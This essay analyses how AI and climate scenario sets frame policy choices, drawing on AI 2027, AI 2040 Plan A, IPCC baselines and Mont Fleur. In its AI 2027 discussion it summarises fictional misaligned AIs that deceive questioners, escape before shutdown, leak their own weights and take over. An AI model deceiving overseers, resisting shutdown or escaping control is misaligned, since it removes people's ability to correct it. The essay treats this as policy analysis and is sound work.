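Grace's main complaint in 2022 was that people who feared AI might kill everyone had not examined the option of slowing it down. Such proposals, she wrote, had mostly met with "of course not", and the conversation then moved on. She found it odd that the same people would spend decades on the enormously ambitious technical project of making a superintelligence safe, yet reject an ambitious political project for being ambitious. She thought a slowdown deserved a good deal of thought and that "probably" was a better first guess than "no", though she didn't claim it was certainly right.

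She blamed part of this on the idea that technology follows an inevitable path, and countered it with cases where people had held back valuable technology. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have largely avoided human cloning without explicitly agreeing to. These cases show that restraint is possible, but not that it would be wise or equally easy for AI, where far more money is at stake.

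Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found similar assumptions in the US Senate. She analysed six hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. One theme she identified was that AI is inevitable. A scientist from the chip company Nvidia said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned the experts who wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

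Blumenthal sounds a little like White's gambler, who predicts what he will do when he ought to be deciding. The comparison is only partly fair, since one senator can't order a pause and can reasonably forecast what the other 99 will do. But he could decide what his subcommittee examined and which bills he wrote, and for those decisions the forecast was a poor substitute for asking whether a pause was a good idea.

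Grace said she was describing her own circle, and the subject has since become much more public. Rendall and colleagues cite an NPR report that President Trump was playing down calls for an AI slowdown by September 2026. Still, people can discuss a slowdown widely without examining it as an option.

A decision axis might even help here, because a team with "pause" at one end of its diagram has to imagine a pause in some detail, which Grace's friends were not doing. But the word "pause" covers many different acts. Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes researchers refusing certain work, funders moving their money, companies agreeing in advance when to stop, and governments restricting the supply of chips. A diagram that puts all of these under "pause" shows what a slowdown might lead to but not who could start one.

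### Framing and support for policy

Leach's transcripts show what people said in the hearings, but not whether talk of inevitability changed anyone's view of a policy. The senators may have doubted that a pause was possible before any witness spoke. Testing this would take an experiment in which everyone reads about the same policy, but AI progress is described to some people, chosen at random, as a race or as inevitable, and to the others as a series of decisions. Participants would then say whether they supported the policy.

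*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experimental results on a related question. Believing that an AI system had predicted their choice could lead people to give up a guaranteed reward, even without social pressure or a strategic reason to do so. The paper's explanation is that people tied their expected actions to the prediction and so regarded fewer futures as plausible.

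This gives some support to Robinson's worry about prediction, but it concerns individual choices about rewards, which are very different from a citizen's judgment of an AI treaty. The participants also faced a prediction of what they would do, whereas a scenario set offers several futures. Showing people two futures might widen their thinking, even if telling them only one narrows it.

### What a branch point makes visible

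*AI 2027* is a good test of that possibility. With only the Race ending, it would have been a single forecast of disaster. Its other ending, in which the committee votes the other way, makes it plain that somebody could have chosen differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes racing, accordingly lists the story as one that predicts a US–China race without endorsing it.

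Some readers still find the story fatalistic. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the story's intelligence explosion as continuing "inexorably along its exponential path" before the two endings. This understates the role of the vote but is a fair reaction to the events before it. OpenBrain chooses to concentrate on AI that automates research, and China chooses to pool its companies' computing power, but the story offers no alternative ending for either choice. A branch point draws attention to one decision and can make the earlier ones look inevitable.

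Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist, found a way to show more of them. As Hughes describes it, the "escalation ladder" in Kahn's 1965 book *On Escalation* divided the path from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war into seven stages, with thresholds between them. A side had to act to cross a threshold, and it could climb down as well as up. The ladder gave officials a series of points at which somebody could still stop, at a time when many Americans thought Soviet intentions were unknowable and hostile. Its weakness was that it assumed rational players, and Kahn admitted that a government might attack cities simply because it hadn't thought the matter through.

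Most people can also treat a government's decision as an outside event without being misled. A bank in Singapore can't choose whether the US government races to develop AI. Unless it planned to lobby American officials, it would gain little from a diagram showing that they could act differently. The objection that a decision axis hides who decides is serious when the audience includes the people who decide, or citizens and campaigners who might put pressure on them. AI scenarios that aim to start a public debate have that audience.

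### One vote and one company

A scenario can also make the opposite mistake and give somebody more power than they would have. The committee in *AI 2027* can change the course of history with one vote because OpenBrain is far enough ahead for its decisions to matter more than anyone else's. The review on MIRI's website argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others differ from one another and are close together, and that treating them as one leader with rivals at least three months behind gets the situation badly wrong. Researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, which helps the companies behind catch up.

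One of the story's authors replied that the team's war games keep the companies separate, and that he now thought the race was closer than he once had. He still thought it reasonable to guess that in a few years one company would be a couple of months ahead.

What a vote can achieve depends heavily on the number of companies. Suppose any leading company would agree to slow down with probability 0.8. The chance of a slowdown is then 0.8 if only one company matters, but 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, if five must all agree and they decide independently. A frightening accident or a new law would push the companies in the same direction and raise that figure. But a reader who learns from the story that one committee can slow AI down may badly overestimate what a single board of directors could do.

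Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem called the unilateralist's curse. When many actors can each take a risky step alone, the least cautious of them may determine what happens to everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects had no realistic chance of leading the field, so the number of decisions that matter is more than one but fewer than 72.

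A country can also stand in for too many actors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage arguing that the actual AGI race is mostly between companies based in the US. If so, an axis labelled "US–China race" attributes to two governments decisions that a handful of chief executives are making. Those executives disagree about China. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports to slow Chinese AI down, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called such controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. Both companies want the United States to win, so a scenario in which "the US races" doesn't show which company's approach the country follows.

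## How a scenario set can presuppose a policy

Another criticism of decision axes is that they presuppose a policy. A scenario set does this when its selection of futures makes one option look best before anyone has compared the options fairly. This can happen unintentionally, even when every figure is correct.

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to build a flood wall for £10 million. A big storm in the next decade would do £60 million of damage without the wall and £20 million with it. The table gives the town's total cost in millions of pounds.

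| | Big storm | No big storm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Build the wall** | 30 | 10 |
| **Don't build it** | 60 | 0 |

The wall is worth building if the chance of a big storm is above 25%. A consultant who favours it could pair it with good luck by writing two futures, one in which the town builds the wall and no storm comes, and one in which the town doesn't build it and a storm does. Comparing the two makes the wall seem to save £50 million, although it would save only £30 million in a storm and would waste £10 million without one.

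Missing combinations are harder to spot. If both futures include the storm, luck doesn't skew the comparison and the saving of £30 million is correct. But the council never sees what happens in a decade without a storm, or in one where a storm breaches the wall.

A baseline, the future against which planners measure a policy's effect, can also include the policy itself. Suppose the council's flood plan includes grants for householders to raise their floors, which would cut the damage from £60 million to £35 million if no wall is built. If the "no action" future assumes raised floors, planners won't count that £25 million reduction as a benefit of the plan. The plan will then look less useful than it is, which would suit its opponents.

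The names of the scenarios can also influence the choice. If the consultant calls them "Safe Harbour" and "Underwater", the councillors know which one to prefer before they read any of the figures.

Van der Heijden's table tests every strategy against every scenario, so no combination is missing and no strategy looks good just because it was paired with a favourable future. Authors who build a strategy into each future lose these benefits. Even a table like his can leave out a whole scenario, though. The British government's first AI scenarios deliberately included no largely favourable future, so departments couldn't see the downsides of a precaution in a world where AI would have gone well without it.

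### Luck in the Slowdown ending

After the committee in *AI 2027* votes to slow down, nearly everything goes right. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its work, and the copies contradict one another because they can no longer agree on a story. OpenBrain then has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and Agent-4 doesn't resist. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain temporarily loses its lead over DeepCent. China considers going to war but doesn't, and the officials and executives who control the American AI keep the 2028 election mostly fair.

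The reviewer on MIRI's website found "wildly optimistic miracles" in this ending and disputes several of these steps. The reviewer expects Agent-4 to foresee its shutdown and escape beforehand, partly because it will have read *AI 2027*. National leaders would probably respond to signs of misalignment by asking for better oversight, as they would with human staff, but they would need a fundamentally different kind of AI. If one country went back to a weaker model, the other would overtake it. If both paused, people who wanted faster progress would take the models to other countries. The reviewer also expects both governments to cheat on any agreement.

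An ending that needs several things to go well can be unlikely even if each is fairly likely. Suppose four events each have a 60% chance, a number invented for illustration: Agent-4 does not resist shutdown, the new alignment method works, China holds back, and the committee behaves well. If the events are independent, the chance of all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. In reality they would be linked, since an aligned AI could help with the others.

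*AI 2027* accepts much of this. One footnote describes people who mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds, "We emphatically are not doing this". Another explains that the second ending was harder to write because it had to end well. In comments on the AI Futures Project's follow-up story, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo later admitted it was a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". The MIRI reviewer grants that the Slowdown ending wasn't meant to be realistic and calls it an "exercise in hope", which is fine as long as it is labeled as one.

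These replies are a good answer to the charge that *AI 2027* disguises a recommendation as a forecast. But a pair of endings can presuppose a policy even if nobody intends it to. *AI 2027* compares the result that seemed most plausible after one vote with a good result that its writers were aiming for after the other. This comparison shows little about which vote is better, just as comparing one surgeon's typical patient with another's best patient would show little about which surgeon is better, even if both patients were described accurately.

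### What the two endings leave open

Let f be the probability that OpenBrain's quick fixes would work, and s the probability that slowing down for more careful research would. If success is equally good either way, and failure equally bad, slowing down is better whenever s is greater than f. *AI 2027* shows the quick fixes failing and the careful research succeeding. Both results are possible if f is 0.1 and s is 0.6, but also if f is 0.7 and s is 0.5. The second pair might hold if, for example, the delay could let a careless rival take the lead. The endings illustrate how slowing down could help, but they don't show which pair is closer to the truth.

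Many people in the industry expect one of the missing futures, in which the company carries on and things go well. *AI 2027* reports in a note, based on private conversations, that most people at the leading AI companies don't seem to think they will need to slow down at all. They would put f close to 1.

The MIRI reviewer seems to think that f and s are both low, but still wants a slowdown. The reviewer thinks people will probably be safe if they reach 2050 without handing the planet over to AI or causing some other huge disaster. The case for slowing down doesn't depend on the lucky ending, so finding that ending absurd doesn't refute it.

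The other missing future, a slowdown that fails, matters to people in power. US Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). When an interviewer asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

The AI Futures Project's follow-up story describes a less lucky slowdown. The president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, but Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it later leaks its own weights to the world. More than a dozen countries start using it. A treaty eventually shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for some months. Humanity survives but gives up three-quarters of space to misaligned AIs, which is much worse than the original Slowdown ending but much better than the Race ending.

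Even this story doesn't isolate the effect of bad luck, because it also assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027* and that the US government reacts more competently. Its author says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is partly why one company in the story succeeds at it.

The reviewer suggests that Kokotajlo, who has run many tabletop exercises on these events, could publish statistics on how they ended. A count of how often groups slowed down and the exercise still ended in disaster would be more informative about s than any single ending, although it would partly reflect what the players already believed.

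### Emissions cuts in the climate baseline

Climate researchers have disagreed about whether the IPCC's reference scenarios are free of climate policy. These scenarios describe future emissions if governments do nothing specifically to reduce them, and policy-makers use them to see how much they still have to cut. Pielke, Wigley and Green (2008), in *Dangerous assumptions*, argued that the scenarios already included most of those cuts.

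Pielke and his colleagues started from four numbers that multiply to give carbon dioxide emissions: population, economic output per person, energy used per unit of output, and carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy. The last two depend heavily on technology. They froze technology at its 1990 level, calculated total emissions to 2100, and compared the result with the reference scenarios, in which technology improves without any climate policy.

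Based on the median of the reference scenarios, stabilising carbon dioxide at about 500 parts per million would require cutting emissions by 2,011 billion tonnes of carbon from the frozen-technology level. About 1,550 billion tonnes of this, or 77%, happened automatically in the scenarios, which left about 460 billion tonnes, or 23%, for climate policy. The automatic share ranged from 57% to 96% across the scenarios examined.

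These cuts follow from annual rates that can look modest. If energy use per unit of output falls by 1% a year, it falls by about 63% over a century. Most of the scenarios assumed a faster decline, but the three researchers thought 1% would be very difficult to sustain even with a substantial policy effort. The IPCC mentioned in its full report that the baselines assumed significant technological change, but left this out of its summary for policy-makers.

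As evidence that the scenarios were too hopeful, *Dangerous assumptions* compared them with what happened from 2000 to 2005. All the scenarios had energy use per unit of output falling during the 2000s, but it had risen, as had emissions per unit of energy. One estimate had China's emissions growing by 11% to 13% a year over the decade, while the scenarios had Asian emissions growing by 2.6% to 4.8% a year.

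Several replies were friendly. A letter to *Nature*, *Long-range energy forecasts are no more than fairy tales* (2008), largely agreed with the conclusion. Another, *Energy assumptions were reasonable at the time, but not now* (2008), accepted the criticism but defended the original scenario writers.

Other researchers questioned how much a few years of emissions data could show about the long term. In *Do recent emission trends imply higher emissions forever?*, van Vuuren and Riahi (2008) asked whether there was real proof that the long-term trend had reversed. In *What do near-term observations tell us about long-term developments*, van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) used historical records to show that short-term observations are very poor indicators of long-term emissions.

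This is a good reason not to reject a hundred-year assumption based on five bad years. It affects only the claim that the large cuts in the baselines were unrealistic, not the calculation that the baselines contained them.

The frozen-technology baseline is also biased, because it credits climate policy with improvements that would have happened anyway. Companies cut fuel use to save money, so nobody expects the power stations of 2090 to work like those of 1990. Using the reference scenarios instead may give policy too little credit, since some of the "automatic" improvements might never happen without it. Publishing both figures, as Pielke and his colleagues did, lets readers see how much the estimate depends on the choice of baseline.

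The right baseline also depends on its use. In *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a scientist at Columbia University and NASA responded to a later critique by Pielke and Justin Ritchie by explaining that climate modellers often deliberately use very large increases in carbon dioxide so that the effect stands out from natural variation. Such an increase may be ideal for studying the atmosphere but still be a poor baseline for estimating what a policy would achieve.

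AI planners can make both baseline mistakes. Suppose that in a "no new law" scenario, every company tests its models for dangerous abilities and holds back the ones that fail. A law requiring testing would then seem to add only paperwork. But if companies are testing because they expect such a law, or hope to avoid one, the baseline already contains its effects. A supporter of the law could make the opposite mistake by assuming that safety research would not advance without it, then crediting the law with everything researchers would have discovered anyway.

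### Names and colours

*AI 2027* gives its two endings fairly plain names, "Race" and "Slowdown", but marks Race in red and Slowdown in green. Not everyone thinks the green ending is good. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the story as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

The Brussels scenarios include a stronger example of loaded names. "Licensed Utopia" and "Unstable Pause" start from the same agreement, but someone who saw only the names might conclude that licensing works and pausing doesn't. Readers can check for this influence by calling the futures A and B and asking whether they would still draw the same conclusion.

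### Proposals for restraint and for speed

In July 2026 AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that openly follows the group's own proposal. In it, the US and China act together to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, described the alternative to Axios as a "really scary status quo".

Showing a plan that succeeds beside a status quo that frightens its critics could easily be another case of pairing the preferred policy with good luck. But Kokotajlo does estimate the risk that the plan fails. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him, report that he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. To judge the plan, a reader has to compare that figure with the risk from racing under the same assumptions about alignment.

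The following illustrative figures show why. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is as follows.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Race** | 60% | 4% |
| **Follow the plan** | 20% | 2% |

A pessimist who is 70% sure that alignment is hard should expect a 43% chance of catastrophe from racing and 15% from the plan. An optimist who is only 10% sure should expect about 10% from racing and 4% from the plan. Both find the plan safer, though the optimist may not think six percentage points are worth a ten-year delay. It would be a mistake to compare the pessimist's 15% for the plan with the optimist's 10% for racing and conclude that racing is safer, because neither of them has any reason to believe that.

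Arguments for developing AI quickly often rely on a similar pair of futures, even if nobody writes them out as scenarios. The fictional president's slogan in *AI 2027*, "We win, they lose", echoes the investor Marc Andreessen. It suggests that America either races and wins or holds back and loses to China. The 2024 campaign against California's safety-testing bill used much the same contrast.

This pair leaves out a future in which America races and loses control of its own AI, and one in which both countries slow down. In the racing future, alignment also happens to go well, while in the cautious one China keeps racing even though America slows down. The argument for speed is strong if alignment is easy and China would race whatever America did, so its supporters should try to show that both are true.

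Supporters of restraint, by contrast, need to show that alignment is hard enough to justify the delay and that the other side would keep to a deal.

### A check for readers

A reader can test any pair of futures by holding luck fixed, changing only the policy, and seeing whether the ranking stays the same. Luck here means the conditions that the policy doesn't affect. Whether quick fixes *would* work on Agent-4 is a suitable condition, because the committee's vote can't change it. But a slowdown might cause alignment to succeed, so it would be wrong to hold "alignment succeeds" fixed.

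Applied to *AI 2027*, the check gives six futures. The table assumes for now that no rival overtakes OpenBrain.

| | Quick fixes would work | Only careful research would work | Neither would work in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **The committee carries on** | Aligned superintelligence in December 2027 | AI takes over, as in the Race ending | AI takes over |
| **The committee slows down** | Aligned superintelligence in April 2028 | Humans stay in control, as in the Slowdown ending | AI takes over, unless the delay gives people another chance to stop it |

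If quick fixes would work, carrying on saves four months. If only careful research would work, slowing down prevents a catastrophe. If neither would work, the two votes lead to much the same result. The better vote therefore depends on the column, but far more is at stake in the middle one. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 1,000 times as bad as a four-month delay should vote to slow down if the middle column is more than a thousandth as likely as the left one, even if careful research is unlikely to succeed.

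If DeepCent would instead use the delay to overtake OpenBrain and build a misaligned superintelligence, slowing down would end badly in every column, and carrying on would be better wherever quick fixes would work. On these assumptions, the case for the slowdown depends less on the alignment miracle that critics noticed than on whether OpenBrain can slow down without being overtaken. In the story it can, because the president merges the American companies.

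## Scenarios built on choices on purpose

The slowdown in *AI 2027* requires two choices, the committee's vote and the president's merger. A president might well want a scenario that shows which choices depend on one another and in what order people have to make them. Testing each option separately against outside conditions shows little of this. A strict ban on decisions in scenarios would also rule out normative scenarios, which describe a future their authors want and how to reach it. Planners have written these since at least the 1960s, mostly for people with some power to act on them.

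### Protection, direction and agreement

Hughes compares four scenario exercises by how much influence their users had over the events in them.

| Exercise | User | How the user expected others to behave | User's influence | What the scenarios offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Shell's oil scenarios, 1972** | One company | Predictably, from fixed motives | Low | Protection |
| **Kahn's nuclear scenarios, 1960–65** | Government and military | Mostly predictably | Medium | Protection and ways to act |
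| **French national plan, early 1960s** | Government | As the government directed, given some consent | High | Ways to act and to build consensus |
| **Mont Fleur, 1992** | Many groups | In a range of ways | Low singly, medium to high together | Consensus |

Shell's team sorted the main oil exporters by how much oil they had and how much reason they had to pump it. No country had plenty of both, so supply was bound to tighten. Shell could do almost nothing about this, but its managers were still investing as if oil would stay cheap and plentiful, as it had for decades. They needed to change their plans, and scenarios that left those plans out suited that purpose.

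The French planners were in nearly the opposite position. Their movement, La Prospective, began in 1957 when Gaston Berger founded a centre for studying the future, and Pierre Massé brought its methods into France's Fourth Plan. The French government was using scenarios to plan for France itself, so scenarios limited to things it couldn't influence would have left out most of what the plan was for. Bertrand de Jouvenel, another member of the movement, wanted planners to look for "points of fulcrum on which we can exert pressure".

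However, the government needed other people's consent to build the future it wanted, so the planners wrote "scientific utopias", pictures of a shared goal meant to persuade different parts of society to work towards it. This use of scenarios has no equivalent in the wind tunnel, because the wind doesn't depend on people's cooperation.

The ratings of influence are Hughes's own judgements, and he doesn't measure whether the French plan achieved more than it would have without scenarios. His comparison supports the more modest claim that the right place for decisions depends on the user's power. He recommends including the user in the scenario as one of its actors, with stated motives and limited power, so that the exercise doesn't turn into "wishful thinking".

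### Mont Fleur's three questions

The Mont Fleur group met while South Africa was negotiating the end of apartheid. Adam Kahane, a former Shell planner, ran the sessions, and the participants came from across the political spectrum. They agreed to keep positions and values out of the central discussion. Anyone who proposed a story had to convince the others that it was plausible, whether or not they liked it.

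Three questions separated the four futures that van der Heijden's multinational company borrowed:

1. Do the negotiators reach a settlement? If they don't, the non-representative government stays in power (Ostrich).
2. Is the transition quick and decisive? If it isn't, a weak government drifts (Lame Duck).
3. Are the new government's economic policies sustainable? If they aren't, the economy crashes after a burst of spending (Icarus). If they are, growth is slow at first but lasts (Flight of the Flamingos).

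All three questions are about what South Africans would decide, not about things outside their control, such as the price of gold. By van der Heijden's rule, that would make these poor scenarios for the people who wrote them.

However, no participant could answer any of the questions alone. Neither an activist nor a mining executive could bring about a settlement, but they could find out which settlements and policies their opponents would also consider workable. Some later gained much more power. Trevor Manuel, a participant from the African National Congress, became finance minister in 1996, and the third question was then largely his to answer.

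The group's report says that scenarios "find and enlarge the common ground". Its members still disagreed about how the Flamingos future would come about, but they agreed on much of what it would require. This is the participants' own account, written in 1992, so it can't show how the exercise affected later events. South Africa reached a settlement and held a democratic election in 1994, but negotiations were already under way and several other forums were discussing the country's future. Manuel might also have been a cautious finance minister without the Icarus scenario. There is therefore better evidence that the exercise helped its participants understand one another than that it changed the country.

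### Backcasting, step by step

Backcasting, Robinson's alternative to forecasting, starts with a goal. His examples concern energy. In a similar hypothetical case, a country uses 100 units of energy a year, 80 of them from fossil fuels, and wants to use no more than 20 units of fossil fuel a year in 25 years' time.

The planners first estimate how much energy the country will need. If people want 50% more heating, transport and other services, the country would need 150 units at today's efficiency, or 90 if better buildings and machines cut the energy needed for each service by 40%. With fossil fuels limited to 20 units, other sources must provide 70, compared with 20 today. The country therefore has to add 50 units in 25 years, or two a year on average. If it can't build that fast, the planners change the assumptions about demand or efficiency, or weaken the goal, and recalculate.

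They ask what the plan would mean for society, politics, technology and the environment only in the last step. Hughes says this order has become a common template for low-carbon scenarios. Its weakness is that the figures can add up even if nobody has a reason to do what they require. The 40% cut, for example, depends on millions of owners deciding to insulate their buildings, but the calculation leaves those owners out. In his view, such a scenario stays hypothetical until it shows how the relevant people could be led to make the necessary choices.

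The Mont Fleur group started with the people instead and didn't fix the end in advance. Three of its four paths ended badly, and the participants learned as much from those as from the one that ended well.

### A recommendation told as a story

*AI 2040: Plan A* combines a recommended policy with a forecast of its consequences. AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The scenario has six authors, led by Thomas Larsen, and is intended for US policymakers, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the six, said on a Lawfare podcast that the story "assumes the government does what we recommend".

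In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US election. In 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown to China, and China accepts. Both countries declare their large purchases of AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and suspend all new training runs. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power. Most other countries then join.

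Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever they need more time to be sure it is safe. Companies publish nearly all their AI research, though customers' use of AI stays private. Many companies in many countries are allowed to catch up with the leaders. The computing power built under the deal has to be easy to destroy if the deal fails, so China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival country can reach them.

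In one scenario, AI matches the top human experts in every field by 2035, and governments pause AI development there. They spend the next few years using these AIs, under close guard, to work on alignment. In 2040 they start handing over control and resume development toward superintelligence.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the rule behind its plot in *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten. America "makes only good choices", while everyone else behaves naturally, including by trying to thwart America when that benefits them. From an American president's point of view, this is close to van der Heijden's division between strategy and conditions.

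The scenario therefore needs a reason for China to agree. The reason given is that China has similar fears about losing control and social disruption, and is also behind, so an enforced tie would be a gain. Neither side has to trust the other. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

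That estimate and the record of earlier agreements also limit how long the slowdown can safely last. The main US–Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted for decades but had expired by 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, by Alexander's count. The authors chose a delay of about ten years partly because they expect a longer one to collapse.

### The other plans and their odds

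The story also describes what happens if the president chooses differently in 2029.

Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme to widen its lead and spends the extra time on safety. The president merges the big American companies' staff, computing power and algorithms into one project. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to the AIs and risking war.

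Under Plan C, the leading company uses some of its lead for safety work, which gives it a few months at most. The authors score a version with domestic regulation separately and call it C+. Plan D is the default, in which companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. Plan S is an indefinite halt to more capable AI. The authors are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect the agreement behind it to break down within a decade or so, with less progress on alignment by then.

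Hamamoto reports the following estimates from a supplement by Eli Lifland, one of the authors. The time runs from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over from humans. The first three columns of figures are Lifland's medians, assuming the country attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column is the range across five authors.

| Plan | Time | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
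| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A: verified slowdown** | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| **B: sabotage China** | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| **C+: domestic regulation** | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| **C: burn the lead** | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| **D: race** | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| **S: shut it all down** | Not given | Not given | Not given | Counted under "other" |

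The interview page *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives a higher chance, 5–20%, but for Plan A "or something like it", which may explain the difference. The authors' views have also changed, since Lawfare says that Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate by August. Hamamoto's range is better for the plan itself, because it comes from the authors' own comparison and he checked it again in October.

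A president choosing between the plans needs the columns that show each plan's likely results. The last column forecasts the president's own decision, so it mainly helps others, such as a foreign government deciding how much to prepare for a race. A campaigner needs both kinds of estimate. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 points, because that chance is 47 points higher under Plan A.

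That calculation assumes the plan causes the whole difference. A government capable of negotiating Plan A might also handle a race better than most, in which case some of the 47 points are due to the government and not the plan. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. His co-authors disagree widely on some of the figures, putting the chance of an AI takeover under Plan C anywhere from about 20% to about 70%.

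The plans make a fairer comparison than the two endings of *AI 2027*, because China follows the same rule in most of them. It accepts a slowdown if it can verify it and refuses otherwise. The United States lets Chinese inspectors into its data centres in Plan A but not in Plans B, C and D, where talks fail as a result. An American choice therefore determines whether there is a deal.

The plans differ much less in things no president controls. In all of them, AI would be ready to automate its own research in about 2030, so a reader who thinks superintelligence is decades away learns little from comparing them. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that such a reader should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

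The authors know their advice depends on outside conditions. Kokotajlo says that if deals with China could last for decades, that would be a strong argument for something more like Plan S. If neither country could trust the other through a ten-year slowdown, they would need something faster than Plan A. The duration of a deal and the difficulty of alignment would both make good axes for testing the plans.

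### The politics the plan takes for granted

A reader commenting under AI Futures Project's announcement objects that the story assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028. These leaders would have to believe that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy can't be separated from relations with China. The commenter thinks most politicians see AI policy and relations with China as unrelated subjects and would find the idea of superintelligence absurd.

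In the story, events persuade the presidential candidates. By 2028 AI is disrupting several professions, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. Some real events also support this. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI research. But those employees already worked on AI, so their letter is weak evidence of what a presidential candidate would come to believe. Job losses might equally lead a candidate to promise retraining or a tax on data centres, without mentioning China.

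How much the objection matters depends on the reader. A president already weighing a slowdown doesn't need the story to explain how presidents come to consider one, but a campaigner does, because campaigners are trying to get presidents to consider it.

The same commenter points out that the story never considers the government taking over the AI companies. The Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, might provide the authority. The companies are unpopular, and a takeover is a simpler promise than a treaty. The United States has also taken drastic measures before, such as banning alcohol. The commenter doubts that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

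This is only partly right about the story, since the merged project in Plan B is ultimately under the president's control. But no scenario in the set combines a takeover with a deal with China. Plan A is designed to prevent anyone from gaining a monopoly on AI, and Kokotajlo regards a president with sole command of an army of superintelligences as a serious danger. Those are reasons not to recommend such a takeover, but they are also reasons to show one going badly rather than leave it out. If it is one of the likelier things a frightened government would do, officials need to see it beside the other plans.

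Something similar happened in one of the authors' tabletop exercises. The AIs were successfully aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

### When choices belong in the story

Mont Fleur and *AI 2040* suggest some conditions that a scenario built on choices must meet to avoid misleading its users. One is that it names the people who choose. *AI 2040* has a president who makes an offer and regulators who approve or reject particular AIs, so readers can ask whether each would act that way. The energy backcast, by contrast, includes a 40% improvement in efficiency but does not name anyone responsible for it.

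The authors also have to state their goal and separate their recommendations from their forecasts. Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A before publication, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Kokotajlo admits the story could have been clearer. His general rule is that everything is a prediction except the main recommendations, which a supplement lists.

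Some details combine a recommendation with a prediction. In the story, the government pays each American adult $45,000 in 2032 from fees on computing power and robots, while people abroad get an average of $1,200. The authors recommend sharing the money with foreigners but would like the shares to be equal in the long run. The gap is their guess at what American politics would allow, though without that explanation a reader could easily mistake it for something they recommend.

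A scenario can be honestly labelled and still be an unfair test. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, a policy commentator, as saying it is "not very hard to design a scenario that implicitly favours a particular outcome". The response answers in general terms with what it calls scenario scrutiny, the idea that many plans look good until somebody tries to write out, step by step, how they would succeed, and the attempt exposes the gaps.

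The published story has little serious domestic regulation before the deal with China. Kokotajlo revised the plan after criticism, deciding that the United States should regulate its own companies first, because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted some of the burden. But a story in which the plan succeeds tests only whether one path is coherent, so the authors also have to show the plan failing.

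They do this in separate branches, including one in which regulators wrongly approve a dangerous AI, which they consider the most likely failure. They have also run about 100 tabletop exercises, roughly ten of which began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these went much better on average than the others, though several still ended badly. Ten or so games are too few to establish how often the plan would fail, and they skip the hard part by starting with both governments willing. The games are more useful for finding ways the plan could fail that its authors might not have thought of.

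The last condition is that the scenario fixes only the user's choices. *AI 2040* mostly meets it for China, whose motives the authors had to make believable, but does less well with Americans. If the user is a president, "America makes only good choices" also fixes what Congress, the courts, the voters and later presidents will do. The deal has to last from 2029 until 2040, so later presidents' decisions are external conditions for the president who signs it.

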